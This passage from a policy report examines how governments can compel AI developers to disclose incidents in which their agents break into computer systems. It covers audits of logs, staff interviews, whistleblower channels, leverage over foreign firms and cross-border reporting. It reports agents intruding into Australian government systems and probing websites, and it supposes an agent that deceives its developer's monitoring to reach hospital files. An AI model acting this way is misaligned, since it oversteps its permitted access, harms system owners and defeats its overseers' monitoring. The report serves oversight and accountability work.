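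METR's visits to OpenAI show how an outsider can get better evidence by pushing for it. METR originally had two days. OpenAI invited the team back in early August to explain how it had assembled the data, and again in mid-August to provide a more complete set of transcripts, after METR pointed out that its data was incomplete. METR praised OpenAI for this. But an evaluator with a legal right of access could draw its own sample from the full list of runs, without having to notice first what was missing.

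OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also says that it did not want to discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its judgement calls during drafting and editing, though it stands by its findings. This is a good reason to make access compulsory, because evaluators who don't depend on invitations have less reason to worry about discouraging them.

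Repeating a developer's whole search would be impractical. METR used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI to study roughly a week of one incident, and OpenAI spends more than that every day on its wider review. An evaluator could afford to repeat a random part of the search and use the overlap between the two sets of findings to estimate the developer's recall, which is the share of intrusions its search found.

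METR used a less demanding method for a different purpose when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before release in 2025. It asked the company to complete an "assurance checklist", and the answers increased its confidence that its test results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). A similar checklist about logging and monitoring would help an evaluator decide where to look for intrusions. But the answers come from the developer, so they can't reveal a gap that the developer doesn't know about.

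METR has also called for AI companies to log incidents of misbehaviour systematically and, ideally, to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. This is further evidence that a developer's short public list is a poor guide to how many incidents it has had.

### Asking the staff

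Interviews and whistleblower channels work best against concealment. Logs may record that a tool raised an alert on 27 June, but only the people on duty can explain why they let the evaluation continue. Staff may also know which records are poor. The attorneys general's letter quotes a press report in which four people familiar with OpenAI's training practices said that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the enormous amounts of data from several evaluations running at once. An evaluator who heard that would know to check the records from the busiest weeks.

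Investigators should choose whom to interview and speak to them without a manager or company lawyer present, because employees may be under pressure to stay silent. In the German wiki case, employees told Reuters that they had known about the agents' activity and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet, Nolan reported. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees. This did not directly answer the claim about executives, and outsiders cannot tell which account is right. But the public did learn that people inside the company had known, which searching the wiki could not have established for certain.

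An employee is more likely to report a hidden intrusion if more employees know about it. If ten know and each has a 10 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. As with a search, this formula assumes that the individual chances are independent, which they are not if the employees all hold shares in the company or fear the same executive. A company can also restrict knowledge of an incident to two or three people, which reduces the chance to 19 or 27 per cent.

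Legal protection would make each person more willing to speak up. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes among their verification methods partly because they don't depend on the same technology as the other methods. The EU's AI Office has accepted anonymous tips about breaches of the AI Act since November 2025. An Australian channel would need to take tips from employees in California, but California law does not list foreign governments among the recipients to whom disclosures are protected.

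A channel of this kind can only reveal what somebody has noticed. Australia might have learned of the Medicare intrusion through one at any time between 11 August, when OpenAI found it, and the email of 10 September, but as far as anyone knows, no employee had anything to report in June and July.

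## How a national duty reaches a foreign developer

Most frontier developers are American, but their agents can enter a computer in any country. An Australian official who wants to question OpenAI's engineers, read its logs or collect a fine is dealing with a company whose staff, records and money are mostly in the United States.

A parliament can pass a law that applies to conduct abroad, but enforcing it is harder. American courts do not ordinarily collect another country's fines, so a government needs to be able to withhold something the company wants or seize something it owns.

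### Sources of leverage

| Leverage | How a government can use it | Use or proposal over AI incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Market access | Make reporting a condition of selling in the country | In force in the EU; planned in Australia |
| Public contracts | Write a reporting deadline into the contract | The 2026 cases offer no clear example |
| Data-centre approvals | Attach conditions to permission to build or train | Proposed by an Australian parliamentary committee |
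| Local staff and assets | Question employees, or seize property to pay a fine | Australian officials used OpenAI's local team as a contact |
| Criminal jurisdiction | Prosecute conduct abroad that has effects at home | Considered in Australia |
| Diplomatic pressure | Complain to executives, or threaten new laws | Used by Australia, Singapore and Canada |

Market access is the most dependable of these, because a company can escape the duty only by giving up its revenue from that market. The EU already ties its reporting duty to market access. Article 54 of the AI Act also requires providers based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, who must cooperate with the AI Office.

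A small country has less leverage over a foreign developer. If Singapore shut out OpenAI, its own businesses would lose a tool they rely on, and the company would still keep most of its customers. The developer's home government may also retaliate. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American technology companies.

A government can set terms in a public contract without passing a law. It could require the company to notify it within 72 hours of any intrusion into government systems, and end the contract if the company failed to do so. But the threat of losing a small contract is weak, and an agency that has built a service around a model may not want to switch it off.

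Australia has an unusual opportunity to impose a reporting duty, because OpenAI and Anthropic were both waiting for data centre approvals there when they gave evidence in October. Xinhua reported that the parliamentary committee on AI proposed giving security agencies early access to new models as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia. As worded, that condition would not cover a model trained in Texas, which could break into an Australian server just as easily. The government could instead make approval depend on the company reporting its models' intrusions into Australian systems, wherever the models ran. It would have to set this condition before granting approval, though a finished data centre would still be a valuable asset to enforce a fine against.

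Local staff are of limited help to a government trying to reach a foreign developer. When the Signals Directorate contacted OpenAI's Australian team about the Medicare intrusion, it still needed a call with security staff in San Francisco. K. Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, said earlier in 2026 that many frontier companies had engineering teams in the country and that agencies worked closely with them. Singapore Law Watch's *Operators of critical services in S'pore must urgently raise defences* reports that those agencies still had no direct access to Anthropic's Mythos model at the time.

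Australia's computer crime laws apply to conduct overseas if the result occurs at least partly in Australia, but a prosecutor needs the Attorney-General's consent to charge a foreign company for something it did wholly outside the country. ITPro reported that, after the Medicare disclosure, a government taskforce was to consider whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to police. Intent was probably a bigger obstacle to prosecution than jurisdiction, since nobody has shown that a person intended the intrusion.

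Governments used diplomatic pressure most often in 2026, and it may have worked. On 23 September Albanese told Altman by phone that the delay and the use of a public mailbox were unacceptable, according to Whiteman, Gold and Saltman, in *'Extreme concern' over first known AI hack of a government system*. Eight days later OpenAI told the Signals Directorate about the intrusion into the New South Wales bushfire data. It gave this notice two days after discovering the intrusion, compared with 30 days for the Medicare notice. But OpenAI was by then also facing bad publicity and a parliamentary hearing, so the call may have made little difference by itself.

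Canada gained access to OpenAI's internal rules by threatening to legislate, though over a shooting rather than an intrusion by a model. In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had earlier banned her from ChatGPT because of worrying conversations but had not alerted the police. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, met the company in March and told it that all options were on the table. *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports Solomon's statement that the country's AI safety institute had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" by 10 April. The company also promised a direct contact for the federal police. Protocols show how a company plans to handle incidents, but Canada would need logs to learn what the company's agents had done.

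### Singapore's request and Canada's position

On 13 October Shanmugam said that Singapore and other countries had asked the major AI companies to be fully and immediately transparent about incidents. He had met representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon during Singapore's annual cyber security conference, and he cited Australia's experience as the reason for early notice. "We need to know something when it happens," he told reporters (Chee, 2026, *S'pore asks AI firms for full transparency after Australian government hack*).

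Shanmugam said the companies had generally "expressed an attitude of cooperation", then added, "But I would say it's a work in progress." He wanted faster information of a certain quality, but reported no firm commitment from the companies and mentioned no agreed deadline, recipient or list of reportable events.

His request is compatible with his colleague Tan Kiat How's view that Singapore must not depend on such notices. Shanmugam accepted that companies can pass on only what they know. On Singapore's bargaining position, he said that the companies had the technology, platforms and resources, and that "countries have to work with them".

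Officials from Australia, Brunei, China, Estonia, Finland, Indonesia, the United States and the United Nations attended one of the week's meetings, along with Anthropic, Apple, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and the security company Palo Alto Networks. Shanmugam did not name the governments that joined Singapore's request, so the attendance of American and Chinese officials is not evidence that either country joined it.

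Canada was more cautious in public. In late September its industry department said it was following the Australian case closely, according to Global News' *Canada watching OpenAI's Australia hack 'closely,' officials say* (2026). The department had just finished a two-month consultation on AI transparency that covered oversight of agents and incidents. On 30 September Transluce, the research laboratory that had found agents probing American government websites, said agents had also tried to hack a Canadian one. Canada saw no sign that its systems were compromised, according to Reuters' *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, research firm says* (2026). A law covering only successful intrusions would not have required anyone to report that attempt.

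### One event and several authorities

Even within one country, a single intrusion can involve several public bodies. The bushfire data belonged to the New South Wales parks service. OpenAI notified the federal Signals Directorate, while the state's environment department worked with the state cyber security agency on the investigation, according to Cybernews' *OpenAI agent hacks another Australian government system*.

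The number of reports grows when the event crosses borders. Suppose that in March 2027 an agent deceives its Californian developer's monitoring, breaks into a German hospital and copies patients' files. Nobody is hurt. If the event met every legal definition, the reports would be:

| Who reports | To whom | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | New York's AI office | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
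| Developer, if it signed the EU code | EU AI Office | 5 days from awareness |
| Developer | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery |
| Hospital | German cyber security authority | Warning within 24 hours of awareness |
| Hospital | Data-protection authority | 72 hours from awareness, where feasible |

None of the developer's three reports goes to the hospital, so the developer could meet all its deadlines before the hospital's had begun. The definitions also differ, so if the agent had broken in without deceiving its developer, the two American reports would probably not be required, but the European ones still would be.

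A common reporting form would save developers some writing, but it would not settle which events they must report. A developer could simplify reporting by sending every government the same notice within the shortest deadline. Its lawyers might object, because a statement required by one country's law could be used as evidence in another country that doesn't protect those who report.

Sending every authority the same notice can also harm the victim. If OpenAI had reported the Medicare intrusion to the EU in August and followed the code by naming the victim, European officials could have known about an unfixed weakness in an Australian government system before Australia did. Authorities outside the victim's country should therefore receive a version without the victim's name until the victim has repaired the system, unless they need the name to protect someone else.

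### The dispute over British access to American models

A developer's home government may want to be told about an incident before other countries are, or to restrict what the developer tells them. The United States did something similar in September 2026, though with models rather than incident reports.

Britain's AI Security Institute had routinely tested advanced models before release under voluntary agreements. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without giving the institute access. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a House of Commons committee that Anthropic said no organisation outside the United States had the model. But ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes him as writing that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

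Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official said that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. The US government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official had confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

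The White House reversed its position in October after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, according to a Telegraph report cited in LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list them all, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, so his announcement did not establish whether the institute had received Mythos 5.1.

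Narayan said a recent summit with King Charles III helped ministers and technology executives reach the breakthrough. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he replied that a country that relies on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Britain has the best-funded institute of its kind and close ties with Washington. A country with neither would probably find it harder to win such a reversal.

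The American argument could also apply to incident reports. Suppose an agent enters a Japanese ministry's network through an unknown flaw in software that American agencies also use. The US government might ask the developer to tell nobody abroad until those agencies had repaired their systems, because every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. But the ministry would meanwhile be running a system that an intruder had already entered. It is reasonable to delay publication for a few days, but the ministry needs to know immediately.

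A White House request of this kind is not a law, so the developer could refuse it and comply with a Japanese duty to report. Refusing might hurt the developer, given how the administration treated Anthropic in February. If Washington issued a binding order instead, the developer might have to break one country's law to obey the other's. Such an order is plausible, because the American government had already blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national earlier in the year, Business Standard reported.

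Japan could reduce the conflict by limiting the first notice to facts about the ministry's own system, such as when the agent entered, what it reached and which passwords to change. The US government would have little reason to object to most of that. Details of the model and the software flaw could come later, through a channel between the two governments.

### Channels between governments

Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act offers one such channel by letting the European Commission and member states exchange confidential information, where necessary, with regulators in other countries that have agreed to suitable confidentiality arrangements. Arnold and Llerena urge the United States to use it, because the AI Office may soon hold information that matters to American public safety and cyber security. They argue that most of the burden of reporting lies in writing the report, so sharing it with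 an ally brings a large benefit for little extra regulation.

Article 78(5) permits sharing but does not require it, and the word "regulatory" may exclude some of the bodies that most need the information. Australia's planned AI regulator should qualify. The position is less clear for the Australian Signals Directorate, which is an intelligence and cyber security agency, and for Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no regulatory powers. No one appears to have announced a confidentiality arrangement specifically for AI incident reports, and there is no public evidence that such a report has been shared under Article 78(5).

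Under the sharing limits it has proposed for its cyber security bill, Britain could send information to Canada and New Zealand but not to Singapore, Japan or India. Of the three American state laws, only New York's might allow officials to pass incident reports to a foreign government.

The international network of national AI institutes began work in 2024, and its members include Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Its published work mainly covers how to test models. Members may exchange incident information privately, but the network has no publicly known procedure for receiving developers' reports. It might also be a slow route for urgent warnings, since Australia's institute heard about the Medicare intrusion days after the Signals Directorate did.

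The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* in 2025. The framework lists 29 items of information about an incident, seven of them mandatory for anyone who uses it. This common format could help authorities compare reports made under different laws, but the framework provides no channel for submitting them. The OECD also runs a public monitor of AI incidents, but it relies on news coverage and so cannot detect intrusions that nobody has made public.

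On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, Axios reported. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese ministry's computer systems, Beijing might mistake the intrusion for an attack by the American government, and a prompt explanation could prevent retaliation. But Washington could explain only what it knew, and no federal law requires developers to tell it about such intrusions. There is no public evidence that either government has yet used the channel to report an incident.

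A wider agreement would have to overcome American opposition. Altman told the UN Security Council on 23 September that countries need fast, accurate reporting, according to CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites*. Gulf News' *AI-assisted hackers target Canadian government, compromising data* reports that Burnham hopes to agree a global "compact" on AI during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, with prompt incident reporting among its safeguards.

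WPXI's *Carney says data compromised in Canadian cyberattack* reported that Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, welcomed Britain's plans on 1 December, after an attack on his own government's networks. Officials blamed that attack on malicious actors using AI tools, so a duty on developers to report their own rogue agents would not have covered it. The G20 works by consensus, and Trump has already dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".
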